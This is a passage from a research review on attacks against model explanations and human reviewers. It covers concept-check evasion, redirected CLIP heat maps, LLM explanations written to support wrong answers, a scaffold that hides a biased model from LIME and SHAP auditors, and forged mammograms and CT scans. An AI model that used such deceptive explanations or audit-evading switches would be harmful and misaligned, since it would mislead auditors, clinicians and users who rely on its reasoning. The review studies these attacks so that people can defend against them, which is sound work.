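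The check compares the concepts detected in an image with the list for the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, all 45 concepts have to match, or the answer fails the check. For example, a picture of a dog should activate the nine concepts that involve dogs and none of the other 36.

To change the answer from "dog" to "cat", an attacker can leave on the concept that dogs and cats share. The attacker has to switch off the other eight dog concepts, switch on the other eight cat concepts, and leave the remaining 28 off.

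Nanda and colleagues measured how large a perturbation was needed to change the answer and its explanation together. They also tested a simpler safeguard, which accepts an answer only if the model's confidence, after a standard correction, is high enough. The figures are mean L2 distances from the original image. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small clothing pictures in ten classes.

| Dataset | Change the class only | Also pass the confidence check | Also pass the concept check |
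| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 5.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.26 | 0.49 | 3.16 |

The confidence check also adds a requirement, but on CIFAR-10 it made the attack almost no harder. The concept check made the perturbation 17 times as large on CIFAR-10 and 12 times as large on Fashion-MNIST.

At that size, people can notice the attack, so it no longer meets the first condition for an adversarial example. Nanda and colleagues asked online workers to say whether individual pictures had been altered. The workers were right 49.8 percent of the time, no better than guessing, when the attack had changed only the class, and 85 percent of the time when it had also passed the concept check. They knew that some of the pictures were altered, which a reviewer in ordinary work would not know.

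The size of the change needed varied widely between pictures. On CIFAR-10 the standard deviation was 5.62, larger than the mean of 5.31, so some pictures must have needed far less than the mean. The figures also come from a single attack algorithm, and a better one might pass the check with a smaller change.

The check was less reliable against attackers who ignored it. On the two ten-class datasets, it caught at least 98 percent of attacks made with most ordinary methods, but only 41 percent of those made on CIFAR-10 with DeepFool, which looks for a very small change to the image that will change its class. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it caught between 45 and 50 percent whatever the method. Nanda and colleagues give no figures for a joint attack on CIFAR-100.

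The pass mark may explain part of the weakness on CIFAR-100. Nanda and colleagues required only 98 percent of the concepts to match, to avoid failing too many ordinary answers. The dataset's 100 classes give 4,950 concepts, one for each pair of classes, and any given class involves 99 of them. A detector that found no concepts in a picture would still agree with every class on the other 4,851, which is exactly 98 percent. In principle, an attack that only stopped the detector from finding concepts could therefore pass for any answer. The classifier was also much less accurate on this dataset, at 59 percent before any attack.

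### Why the results differ

A saliency map constrains the attacker little, because the same highlighted lump can be consistent with either "cyst" or "cancer". Zhang and colleagues accepted any map with a moderate overlap. The concept check on CIFAR-10 is stricter, accepting only one pattern of 45 yes-or-no answers for each class. The concept detector also uses the same internal representation as the classifier, so the attacker has to make that representation resemble, for example, a cat in many respects at once. An ordinary attack only has to push it over the boundary between two classes.

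The two experiments also differ in method and image size. Zhang and colleagues fixed the size of the perturbation and counted successes, while Nanda and colleagues let it grow and measured its size. Zhang and colleagues used ImageNet pictures, which contain about 150,000 numbers each, and Nanda and colleagues used CIFAR-10 pictures, which contain about 3,000. Ghorbani and colleagues found maps on CIFAR-10 harder to manipulate than maps on ImageNet, as they would expect from their argument about high dimensions. Some of the difficulty that Nanda and colleagues found may therefore come from the small pictures. Testing both kinds of explanation on the same images would show how much.

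The tighter link also makes the explanation harder for a person to read. A person can look at a saliency map, but the dog-and-cat concept might stand for paws, the absence of stripes, or some mixture that has no name. Nanda and colleagues accepted this so that a computer could do the checking. A radiologist couldn't use these 45 concepts to judge a diagnosis, though an automatic check could run before she sees the diagnosis.

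### Newer vision and language models

Attacks on explanations also work on newer models, though their strength varies. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) studied CLIP, a family of models that match pictures with text. CLIP's heat maps show which patches of a picture best match a phrase. The attack redirected these maps without changing any class probability by more than about 0.004.

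The attack changed the explanations more on one dataset than on another. On ImageNet, the most strongly highlighted areas before and after the attack overlapped by 0.45 to 0.55, a substantial shift. On Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, they overlapped by 0.73 to 0.87, so a reviewer comparing the maps would see mostly the same regions highlighted. The attack needs gradients from the model, which an outsider can get for a public model like CLIP but usually not for a private one.

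The architecture may also matter. *eXIAA* (2025) tested an attack on saliency explanations against an older type of image network and a vision transformer, the type that CLIP's newer versions use. The attack worked better on the transformer and changed its predictions less.

Written explanations create a different problem for the attacker, because the text can contradict the changed answer. *JECA²* (Qian, 2026) attacked a model that judges whether a photograph has been tampered with and explains its verdict in prose. The attacker wants the model to call a doctored photograph real. Ordinary attacks on the image often changed the verdict but not the explanation, so the model answered "real" and then mentioned odd textures or edges, which would give anyone who read the text a reason to look again.

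Qian had GPT-4 rate how well each explanation supported the false verdict, on a scale from 1 to 5. Explanations from two ordinary image attacks averaged 2.05 and 2.31, while those from Qian's attack averaged 4.15. The ratings cover only attacks that changed the verdict, so comparing the attacks also requires their success rates. The better of the two ordinary attacks changed the verdict on 72.8 percent of images, and 14.6 percent of the resulting explanations scored 4 or more, so it produced a false verdict with an explanation that supported it on about 11 percent of all images. By the same calculation, Qian's attack did so on about 76 percent.

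However, Qian's full attack alters both the image and the numerical form of the instructions given to the model, and altering the instructions requires an insider or a compromised system. A version that altered only the image still changed the verdict 80.3 percent of the time, but the comparison of explanations leaves it out. We therefore don't know how often someone who can only upload a picture could also get a convincing false explanation. Attacks built on one model succeeded only 12 to 18 percent of the time against three private models, GPT-4V, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro, which are now several generations old. GPT-4's rating shows that the explanation agrees with the verdict, but not that a person would believe it.

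### Signals, software and transactions

Most of this evidence comes from images. *A View on Vulnerabilites* (Pachl, Langer and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on explanations, lists time series and graphs among the least-studied kinds of data.

For time series, Wang and colleagues have a mathematical result on why ordinary attacks scatter the highlighting. Such an attack makes a tiny change at nearly every point, and each change can draw a little attribution to itself. Under some technical conditions, they prove that after one such step the expected attribution outside the stretch the attacker wants highlighted is at least

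c · ε · (d − s),

where ε is the size of the change at each point, d is the number of points in the signal, s is the number in the intended stretch and c is a positive constant. The longer the signal, the more attribution leaks out. This pits the two terms of the optimisation against each other, because the cheapest way to change the answer scatters the explanation.

In their joint attack, Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by altering the signal's rhythm in only a few connected stretches, instead of adding scattered noise. As in Zhang and colleagues' work, the attacker needed full access to the classifier and the explanation method.

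The size of a change to software doesn't show whether it will go unnoticed. Altering one byte may stop a program from running, while adding a large block of code may not. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) therefore replaces the simple distance limit with formal constraints on the real object. The attacker must be able to make the change in practice, the malware must still do its job, the change must survive any clean-up before analysis, and the result must look plausible to a person who inspects it.

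They met these constraints for Android malware by transplanting code from real, harmless apps, and took minutes to produce each working app that evaded a malware detector. So requiring the result to look plausible doesn't necessarily make an attack impractical. But plausibility is much harder to compute than an L2 distance. Code from real apps is a sensible stand-in for code that an analyst would accept, but only an analyst can judge whether it is good enough.

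In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) studied bank fraud detection where staff check transactions as well as the model. Staff look at some fields more closely than others, so they might notice a modest change to the amount but miss a large change to a technical field. Cartella and colleagues therefore measured a perturbation by how much it altered the fields people were likely to check, and adapted existing attacks to keep that measure low. They reported a 100% success rate against the model, with changes that were harder for people to notice.

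Neither of these studies includes a term for the explanation. If the fraud system also showed its reasons, the attacker would have to make those reasons fit too, and they could lead staff to check fields they would otherwise skip. The limit on the perturbation would then depend partly on the explanation.

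## Can a misleading explanation win a reviewer's trust?

An attacker who controls the model, or only the wording of its explanations, can target the reviewer's trust directly, without having to perturb the input. In experiments, this has worked well on people who couldn't check the answer themselves. It is less clear how much of their trust came from the explanation and how much they would have given the answer alone. There is also very little evidence on professionals.

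### Making a biased model look fair

Some reviewers decide whether an organisation should use a model at all. A regulator, for example, may want to know whether a bank's credit model discriminates. Researchers use "fairwashing" to mean making an unfair model look fair.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how the builder of a model can make two popular explanation tools mislead a reviewer. LIME and SHAP explain one decision at a time and need no access to the model's inner workings. To explain a refused loan, each tool makes many altered copies of the application, feeds them to the model and fits a simple formula to the answers. The weights in the formula are the explanation. If the answer changes whenever the applicant's sex does, sex gets a large weight.

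The weakness is that many of the copies look unlike any real applicant, because the tool alters features without regard to how they go together. Slack and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the copies from real cases, and used it to switch between two models:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) if it looks like a copy.

Here f is the biased model and ψ is a harmless one. Real applicants get the biased decision, while the explanation tool mostly measures the harmless model. Some diesel cars passed emissions tests in the same way, by running clean only when they detected a test.

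One of the biased models predicted reoffending from race alone, using records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. After Slack and colleagues disguised it, LIME ranked an invented, irrelevant feature first for every defendant in the test set, and SHAP did so for 84 percent. On German credit data, where the biased model used only gender, an irrelevant feature ranked first in 91 percent of LIME's explanations and 85 percent of SHAP's.

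The model disguised against SHAP agreed with the biased model on only 75 to 91 percent of real cases, presumably because it misclassified some real people as copies and treated them fairly. A disguise built for LIME also failed against SHAP, so an auditor who doesn't announce the tool in advance has some protection. *SHLIME*, a 2025 paper, is one later attempt to defend against these attacks.

### A bail model that law students would have rejected

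Slack and colleagues measured which features the tools ranked highest, but not whether anyone believed the result. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested that in *How do I fool you?*, using a model that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. They recruited 47 law students who knew at least something about bail decisions, and first asked them which features such a model should and shouldn't use. The students' clearest choices were to leave out race and gender and to include earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

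Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two. The model was a readable list of rules, so they could show it to some students to test whether people would accept it if they knew how it worked. Other students saw one of three explanations, each a simpler-looking set of rules that gave nearly the same predictions as the model. The students then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

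| What the student saw | Agreement with the model's predictions | Students who would trust the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Only 41 students took part in this stage, about ten for each version, so the difference between 70 and 88 percent reflects the answers of one or two students. The difference between 10 and 70 percent is harder to attribute to chance. Lakkaraju and Bastani had also warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

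Agreement with the model's predictions, which researchers call fidelity, is a common measure of how good an explanation is. Lakkaraju and Bastani use a small example to prove that perfect fidelity doesn't prevent deception. Suppose two features x₁ and x₂ always have the same value, and people object to the use of x₂ but not x₁. The model and its explanation are

B(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, and E(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₁ ≥ 0.

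If a model relies on an unacceptable feature that perfectly matches an acceptable one, an explanation can cite only the acceptable feature and still agree with the model on every case. Real features rarely match perfectly, but a postcode can carry much of the same information as race.

In the bail study, the rules that won the most trust gave the same prediction as the rejected model for 98.2 percent of defendants, so a court that adopted those rules would make almost the same decisions as one that used the model. The students seem to have judged the model by the features listed in the explanation, as their written reasons suggest. An auditor who compared the model's predictions for black and white defendants could find a disparity whatever features the explanation listed. The same comparison would expose the disguised models of Slack and colleagues, which must stay biased on real people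 to be useful to the attacker.

Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students question the model, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted it. The group was very small, but the result suggests that an explanation is riskier when the model's owner chooses what it covers.

### Explaining a wrong answer

A reviewer of individual cases faces a different attack, in which the model gives a wrong answer and the attacker words the explanation so that the reviewer trusts it. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) calls this an adversarial explanation attack. To attack a clinical tool this way, someone only needs to control the instructions it follows when writing explanations, or the software that sends them to the screen.

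Fan and colleagues tested the idea on 205 people recruited at a US university and through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person saw 40 multiple-choice questions from a standard test of language models, covering subjects from medicine to history. One was about what keeps food out of the larynx during swallowing. The AI's answer appeared below each question, with a short explanation written by Llama 3.3, an open-weight language model. The answer was correct for 10 questions and wrong for 30.

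Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said whether their main reason was the explanation, their own knowledge, their attitude to AI, or something else. The session took 45 minutes on average, or just over a minute per question.

To measure the attack, Fan and colleagues define the trust miscalibration gap. Write T(u, q, e) for the trust that user u reports on question q after reading explanation e. The gap for a question and a style of explanation s is

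ΔT(q, s) = average of T(u, q, e_A(q, s)) − average of T(u, q, e_B(q)),

where e_A argues for a wrong answer, e_B argues for the correct one, and the averages run over users. If people could tell right from wrong, the gap would be well below zero. A gap of zero means that they trusted wrong answers as much as correct ones.

About 65 percent of ratings were based on the explanation, for both correct and wrong answers. Mean trust in these ratings was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones, so people who relied on the explanation could not tell them apart. People who relied on prior knowledge often could, with mean trust of 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for correct ones.

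Even with prior knowledge, 4.47 is a fairly high rating for a wrong answer. Some participants gave very low ratings, but others must have been confident of something false, and the AI's wrong answer may have confirmed their mistake.

The gap also depended strongly on the question. The table covers all ratings, whatever the reason for them. The figures for correct answers to medium and hard questions follow from Fan and colleagues' regression.

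| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in correct answers | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
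| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |

Participants trusted wrong answers more than correct ones on hard questions and on questions about medicine and business. The patterns for difficulty and subject may partly be the same, since most people know more about history than anatomy. Participants also most trusted explanations that resembled expert communication.

Fan and colleagues report that more educated participants resisted the attack better, but their figures can be read differently. Mean trust in wrong answers hardly varied with education, from 4.34 among people with a doctorate or professional degree to 4.54 among those with some college. Trust in correct answers varied more, from 4.63 among those with only a high school education to 4.97 among those with a master's degree. Education seems to have helped people recognise good answers more than reject bad ones, although a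 clinic worried about missed tumours mainly needs reviewers who reject bad ones.

### How far the trust ratings can be taken

Mean trust was nearly equal, at 4.53 and 4.59 on a seven-point scale. Correct answers may still have earned slightly more trust, but the study couldn't establish this, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.05 to 0.18. Even a difference of 0.18 would be small on this scale.

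A more serious concern is that those means leave out people who noticed a mistake. Participants gave their reason after seeing the answer, so these people would probably have chosen "prior knowledge", which the comparison excludes. Over all ratings, trust in wrong answers was about 0.37 points lower than trust in correct ones. The result for explanations still shows what happens when people have nothing else to go on, but it doesn't show that people in general trust wrong and correct answers equally.

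The comparison also changes the answer and the explanation together. Participants saw either a correct answer with an explanation supporting it or a wrong answer with an explanation supporting that. Nobody saw the same wrong answer with a plain explanation or with none, so the study can't show how much trust the wording added. This matters most for the positive gaps, because hard multiple-choice questions tend to include a wrong option that sounds more natural than the right one, and people might have preferred that option without any explanation.

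Three-quarters of the answers were wrong, far more than in ordinary use, and people who kept seeing wrong answers may have become warier. On the other hand, Fan and colleagues had other language models rate the explanations beforehand and, after checking them by hand, dropped the least convincing. An attacker could do the same, but the explanations a person comes across by accident would be less convincing. The statistical tests for the different fields treat every rating as independent, although each person gave many, so the differences between fields are less certain than they look.

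Fan and colleagues count continued trust in a wrong answer as success for the attacker, but their participants never had to decide whether to act on an answer. A rating of 4.5 is slightly above the middle of the scale, and some people who gave it would presumably have looked for a second opinion. The study therefore doesn't measure how likely a reviewer is to accept a wrong answer, which we would need to know to calculate an end-to-end attack success rate. Fan and colleagues also point out that their participants weren't trained professionals, whose incentives and knowledge would differ.

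### Separating the explanation from the answer

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, compared AI verdicts given with and without a reason, which Fan and colleagues did not do. Each of 589 Americans saw 20 news headlines, some true and some false. They rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict and could then revise the rating. About half of the participants saw only a label, "true" or "false". The rest also saw a reason written by GPT-3, a language model now several generations old. Around half of the verdicts were wrong.

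A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong label lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. In both cases the label accounted for about 70 percent of the total change in belief, so an attacker who has already made the model wrong gets most of the effect without a deceptive explanation.

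Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not planned this comparison, and the difference may partly reflect how far people's ratings could change. For example, someone who already believes a true headline can't change their rating much when told that it's true.

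People who did well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were no less affected by the misleading explanations. People who trusted AI more were more easily swayed by a wrong label, but adding a misleading explanation increased this effect by about the same amount for them as for others.

Bad logic did weaken the effect. Danry and colleagues sorted the explanations by whether the stated reason, if true, would support the verdict, and participants found explanations less convincing when it would not. For example, "the patient has no family history of cancer" may be true, but it doesn't show that a particular lump is harmless. A reviewer can sometimes check for this fault even when she can't verify the facts, though an attacker can avoid it by stating a false fact that would support the answer.

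*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, also included people who judged trivia, for a total of 1,192 participants. One of its examples treats "the black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are in fact orange, so either the example contains an error or the analysis counted some people as deceived when they had believed something true. The headline results don't depend on the trivia items.

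In another experiment, people could see that the advice was poor. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, showed 50 people maps with several routes and the travel time of each. After participants chose a route, an AI agent recommended one that was typically longer, with an explanation that gave no real reason to take it. The two most effective of the four agents changed people's choices more than 43 percent of the time, and the other two did so 15 and 18 percent of the time. One of the two most effective agents compared its route only with slower ones.

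A fifth agent recommended a poor route without any explicit explanation and changed participants' choices only 10.7 percent of the time. This suggests that explanations had a much larger effect than Danry and colleagues found, but the missing explanation doesn't account for the whole difference. This agent also displayed the routes in a table ranked by speed, which made its bad advice easy to spot. The drive was also imaginary, so participants lost nothing by accepting a few extra minutes.

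### Choosing explanations with a model of the reader

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) learned from data what would persuade people, whereas the explanations discussed so far were based on someone's idea of what people find convincing. In four separate tasks, participants judged whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant will reoffend, whether a text is politically biased, and whether a text is toxic. In each task, they saw the AI's prediction and a score for how far each feature or word supported it.

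Li and Yin first recorded the decisions of 272 people and trained a small neural network to predict those decisions from the case, the AI's prediction and the explanation. The network estimates h(x | f(x), A_f(x)) in the notation used earlier. It was correct 65 to 79 percent of the time, depending on the task.

They then searched for scores that the network predicted would push a person towards a chosen decision. The scores had to add up to support for the AI's actual prediction, so that the display wouldn't contradict itself. This search needs only records of how people have responded to the AI model, not access to the model itself, so those records are worth protecting too.

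In the harmful version, Li and Yin tried to make people's decisions unfair. In the income task, for example, the scores pushed participants to rate men as high earners and women as low earners. Everyone saw the same AI predictions, and the comparison groups saw ordinary LIME or SHAP scores, so any difference between groups came from the explanation. This design isolates the effect of the explanation better than Fan and colleagues' design does.

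Li and Yin measured unfairness as the difference between groups in false positives and, separately, in false negatives. Participants who saw the manipulated scores made significantly less fair decisions in the income, reoffending and political bias tasks, and the result for toxicity was borderline. But in each task, Li and Yin report the effect on only one of the two measures. The attack shifted decisions less consistently than the paper's statement that people are "easily influenced" might suggest.

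Participants mostly rated the manipulated explanations as highly as the ordinary ones for usefulness, transparency and other qualities, though in the toxicity task they trusted the AI more with LIME's scores. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to detect anything abnormal. But they never asked participants whether someone had tampered with the explanation, and each person saw only one kind. The ratings show that the manipulation didn't put people off, but people told to look for it might have noticed it more often.

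The same method can also help people. Li and Yin combined the AI's predictions with estimates of what people would decide alone, which gave more accurate answers than either source. They then chose scores that would lead participants to those answers. This made decisions significantly more accurate in three of the four tasks. The method made no clear difference in the toxicity task, where people were already right more than 80 percent of the time.

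The improved scores no longer described how the AI had reached its prediction. Li and Yin had chosen them for their effect on the reader, as in the harmful version, and participants could not tell from the display which purpose the scores served. A hospital that adopted such explanations to reduce errors would have to trust whoever chose the intended effect, and its doctors could no longer use the explanations as evidence about the model.

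### What is known about professionals

None of these experiments on deliberately misleading explanations tested practising professionals. The law students came closest, but they were judging whether to deploy a model, without a defendant in front of them or a supervisor to answer to.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. A biased model with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. Clinical training and a visible reason weren't enough to protect them from a bad model. The 9.1-point drop combines the effect of the wrong advice with the effect of the explanation, so it can't show that the explanation did harm.

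A professional may be better placed than Fan and colleagues' participants to check an explanation. Suppose the explanation beside a mammogram is that a lump has smooth edges and hasn't grown since last year. The radiologist can look at the edges and, if she has time, open last year's images. In a clear case she relies on her own knowledge, as the more discerning participants did. With a faint lump in dense tissue, she may have little more to go on than the explanation, which would be familiar to her if it were written in her profession's style.

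Asking professionals how much they trust an explanation wouldn't be enough to show whether it influences their decisions. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research in which clinicians expressed scepticism about an AI's advice but followed it anyway. It also cites a radiography study in which the format of the explanation changed how much radiologists relied on the AI, mostly without their noticing. A useful trial would give radiologists the same wrong answer with no explanation, a plain one or a persuasive one, and record which women they called back for further tests.

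## Can people notice a manipulated input?

Whether people notice a manipulated input depends on what the attacker changed. In the earlier example of a mammogram with a visible tumour, the attacker could change pixel values by amounts too small to see, paint healthy-looking tissue over the tumour, or add text to the file for the software to read. People rarely notice the tiny pixel changes, but they still see the tumour. Specialists often miss forged tissue, and a radiologist who reads the forged image perfectly will reach the wrong diagnosis. She can't notice the added text because the screen never shows it.

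### Changes too small to see

A radiologist can overrule a fooled model only if the perturbation hasn't also changed what she sees. Researchers long assumed that perturbations don't affect people, and Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. Nobody can compute a perturbation against a human brain directly, so they built perturbations that fooled ten image networks at once and hoped that these would fool people too. They also put a layer in front of the networks that blurred each picture roughly as the eye does.

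Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by random patterns, and then chose between two answers such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, Elsayed and colleagues flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped perturbation is just as noisy but has almost no effect on a network.

People made more mistakes when the perturbation was designed to produce the wrong answer than when they saw a clean picture or the flipped control. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane perturbed to make networks classify it as a dog. They chose the attacker's answer significantly more than half the time, so the perturbation did more than make the picture harder to recognise.

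The experiment's conditions were very different from those in a clinic. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, and by up to 40 in the test where neither answer was right. People could see such changes on the screen, but without a time limit they generally weren't fooled into mistaking a cat for a dog. Even the quickest readings in the German screening study took a median of 16 seconds for four images, which gave radiologists about sixty times as long per image as people had in the experiment.

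*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes what appears to be the same brief-viewing experiment and reports an error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the flipped control. When 50 other people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they were wrong 13.5 percent of the time with the perturbation and 8.9 percent with the control. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that a perturbation this large may simply cover up useful parts of the picture.

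Their main experiments used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 on the same scale, and had no time limit. Each person saw two versions of one picture side by side and chose which looked more like, for example, a cat. Sometimes the picture showed something unrelated, such as an omelette, so only the perturbations could guide the choice.

In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, people's choices leaned in the attacker's direction by about 3 to 7 percentage points. In the experiment that compared two wrong classes, people shown the smallest perturbation made the choice it favoured 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A network that was not used to build the perturbations made that choice 85.3 percent of the time. People made few mistakes when naming a single picture, even with the largest perturbation.

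The effect is real, but it appeared only when participants were asked an odd question. A reviewer looks at a single image to decide what it shows, and a visible tumour will dominate her answer. A bias of a few points might matter for a faint shadow that she could call either way, but neither experiment tested this, since both used everyday pictures and ordinary volunteers. Some of the apparent agreement between people and networks may also come from how experimenters ask the question. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) reports that agreement was weak on several other kinds of adversarial image, and fell to near chance once the experiments controlled for factors such as which answers participants could choose from.

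### Small by the numbers, but not to the eye

One result doesn't fit this reassuring picture. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) built their perturbations with networks trained to resist adversarial examples. Faint patterns that mean nothing to a person can fool an ordinary network but mostly have little effect on these, so a perturbation that fools them has to look more like the real features of another animal.

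Gaziv and colleagues showed people pictures of animals for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to pick one of nine animal categories. At the largest perturbation tested, measured by L2 distance, about 90 percent of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the perturbation was designed to make people pick a particular wrong animal, they chose it about 60 percent of the time, against 11 percent by chance. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network barely affected people's answers. Showing the pictures for longer, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference.

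The L2 limit was 30, which is equivalent to shifting every colour value in the picture by about 8 percent of its range. A person can see a change of that size, although it is small compared with the distance between two unrelated photographs. People were also asked only to name the animal, not to say whether the picture looked odd.

Defenders can't assume that a limit on L2 distance ensures people still see the same thing. Gaziv and colleagues kept the distance low and changed the class that people saw. If an attacker could do this to a mammogram, the change would mislead the radiologist as well as the model, so she would no longer disagree with it. Attackers can get that result more directly by forging the anatomy.

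### Forged mammograms

*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* tested forged mammograms on both a model and radiologists. The researchers used 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had biopsy-proven cancer. They trained one network to detect cancer and others to add or remove signs of it in the images.

On untouched test images, the detector correctly classified 44 of 74 cancerous images and 319 of 364 healthy ones. Forgeries fooled it on 251 of these 363 correctly classified images (69.1 percent). Removing cancer worked much more often than inserting it, succeeding on 42 of the 44 cancerous images (95.5 percent) compared with 209 of the 319 healthy ones (65.5 percent).

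Five breast imaging radiologists then labeled each of 436 images, half of them forged, as real, not real or impossible to tell. They spotted between 29 and 71 percent of the forgeries. Next they studied 100 examples, each showing a real image, its forged counterpart and the difference between the two, before judging 440 new images.

| Radiologist's experience | Forgeries spotted before training | Forgeries spotted after | Real images recognised before | Real images recognised after |
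| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

The training clearly helped only the radiologist with 12 years' experience, who caught more forgeries and still recognised nearly all the real images. The one with 13 years' experience also caught more, but by then she was rejecting half the real images, so she seems to have become more suspicious without getting better at telling real images from forgeries. The least experienced radiologist got worse at spotting forgeries. Taking longer didn't help either, since the two slowest readers were also the least accurate.

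False alarms would be a serious problem in practice, where forgeries are presumably very rare. In an earlier session, the radiologists didn't know that all 100 images were real, and three of the five recognised only 53 to 60 percent of them as real. Even the best performer, who spotted 71 percent of the forgeries, failed to recognise 6 percent of the real images. At those rates, if 10,000 mammograms included ten forgeries, she would catch about seven of them and wrongly suspect about 600 genuine images, which is more than a clinic could investigate.

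It is tempting to combine the model's results with the radiologists'. If the two were independent, the share of forgeries that fooled the model and also escaped the radiologist would run from

0.691 × (1 − 0.71) = 0.20 to 0.691 × (1 − 0.29) = 0.49,

or 20 to 49 percent. For removed cancers alone, where the radiologists spotted 24 to 68 percent of the forgeries, the same sum gives 31 to 73 percent. The true share could be higher, because the forgeries that fool a model may also be the ones that look most convincing to a person.

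These figures aren't end-to-end attack success rates, because the radiologists made no diagnosis. We don't know how many women they would have wrongly sent home or recalled. They knew that an image might be fake, which they would rarely suspect in ordinary work. But they saw single images at reduced resolution, without the patient's notes or earlier mammograms. A radiologist who has last year's images may notice that a known lump is missing.

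### Radiologists who made the diagnosis

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) used a generator to add and remove lung cancers in CT scans, which are three-dimensional X-ray images. They asked three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, to make diagnoses from 80 scans each. The radiologists spent about ten minutes on each scan. They did not know that 60 of the scans were forgeries or what the experiment was for.

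Radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99 percent of the patients whose scans had a tumour inserted, and judged 94 percent of the patients healthy when the attackers had removed a tumour from the scan. They made only one mistake in 60 readings of untouched scans, so carelessness doesn't explain the errors. Afterwards, only one radiologist mentioned anything unusual, which was some noise in a single scan. A prize-winning screening model was also wrong on nearly every forged scan.

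Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60 percent of the patients with inserted cancers and 87 percent of those with removed ones. These figures come from the paper's introduction. The results section gives 70 and 90 percent, which is the result of counting the screening model as a fourth reader that was wrong every time. Both pairs of figures are imprecise because there were only five scans of each type.

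The warning helped more with inserted tumours than with removed ones, presumably because a radiologist can examine a suspicious lump for signs of forgery but doesn't know where to look for a tumour that is gone. The radiologists correctly identified only 2 of 30 removals, and wrongly suspected a removal at 5 of 23 places where there had never been a tumour.

The quality of the forgery matters, however. When Mirsky and colleagues used a cruder program that pasted ready-made tumours into scans, one of the same radiologists recognised all ten forgeries but also rejected three of ten genuine scans.

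If a scan is forged well, a radiologist has no reason to disagree with the model's output, because her reading and the output are both correct for the forged image. Reviewing the output more carefully won't help her much. She needs other evidence, such as an earlier scan, a biopsy or proof that the file is the one the scanner produced.

### Newer image generators

Those forgeries came from generators trained for the purpose, but general-purpose AI systems can now make medical images from a written request. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study by Mickael Tordjman and colleagues in which 17 radiologists from six countries examined 264 X-rays, half of them artificial. At first the radiologists thought they were rating image quality. When the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, only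 seven had spotted AI-generated images, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

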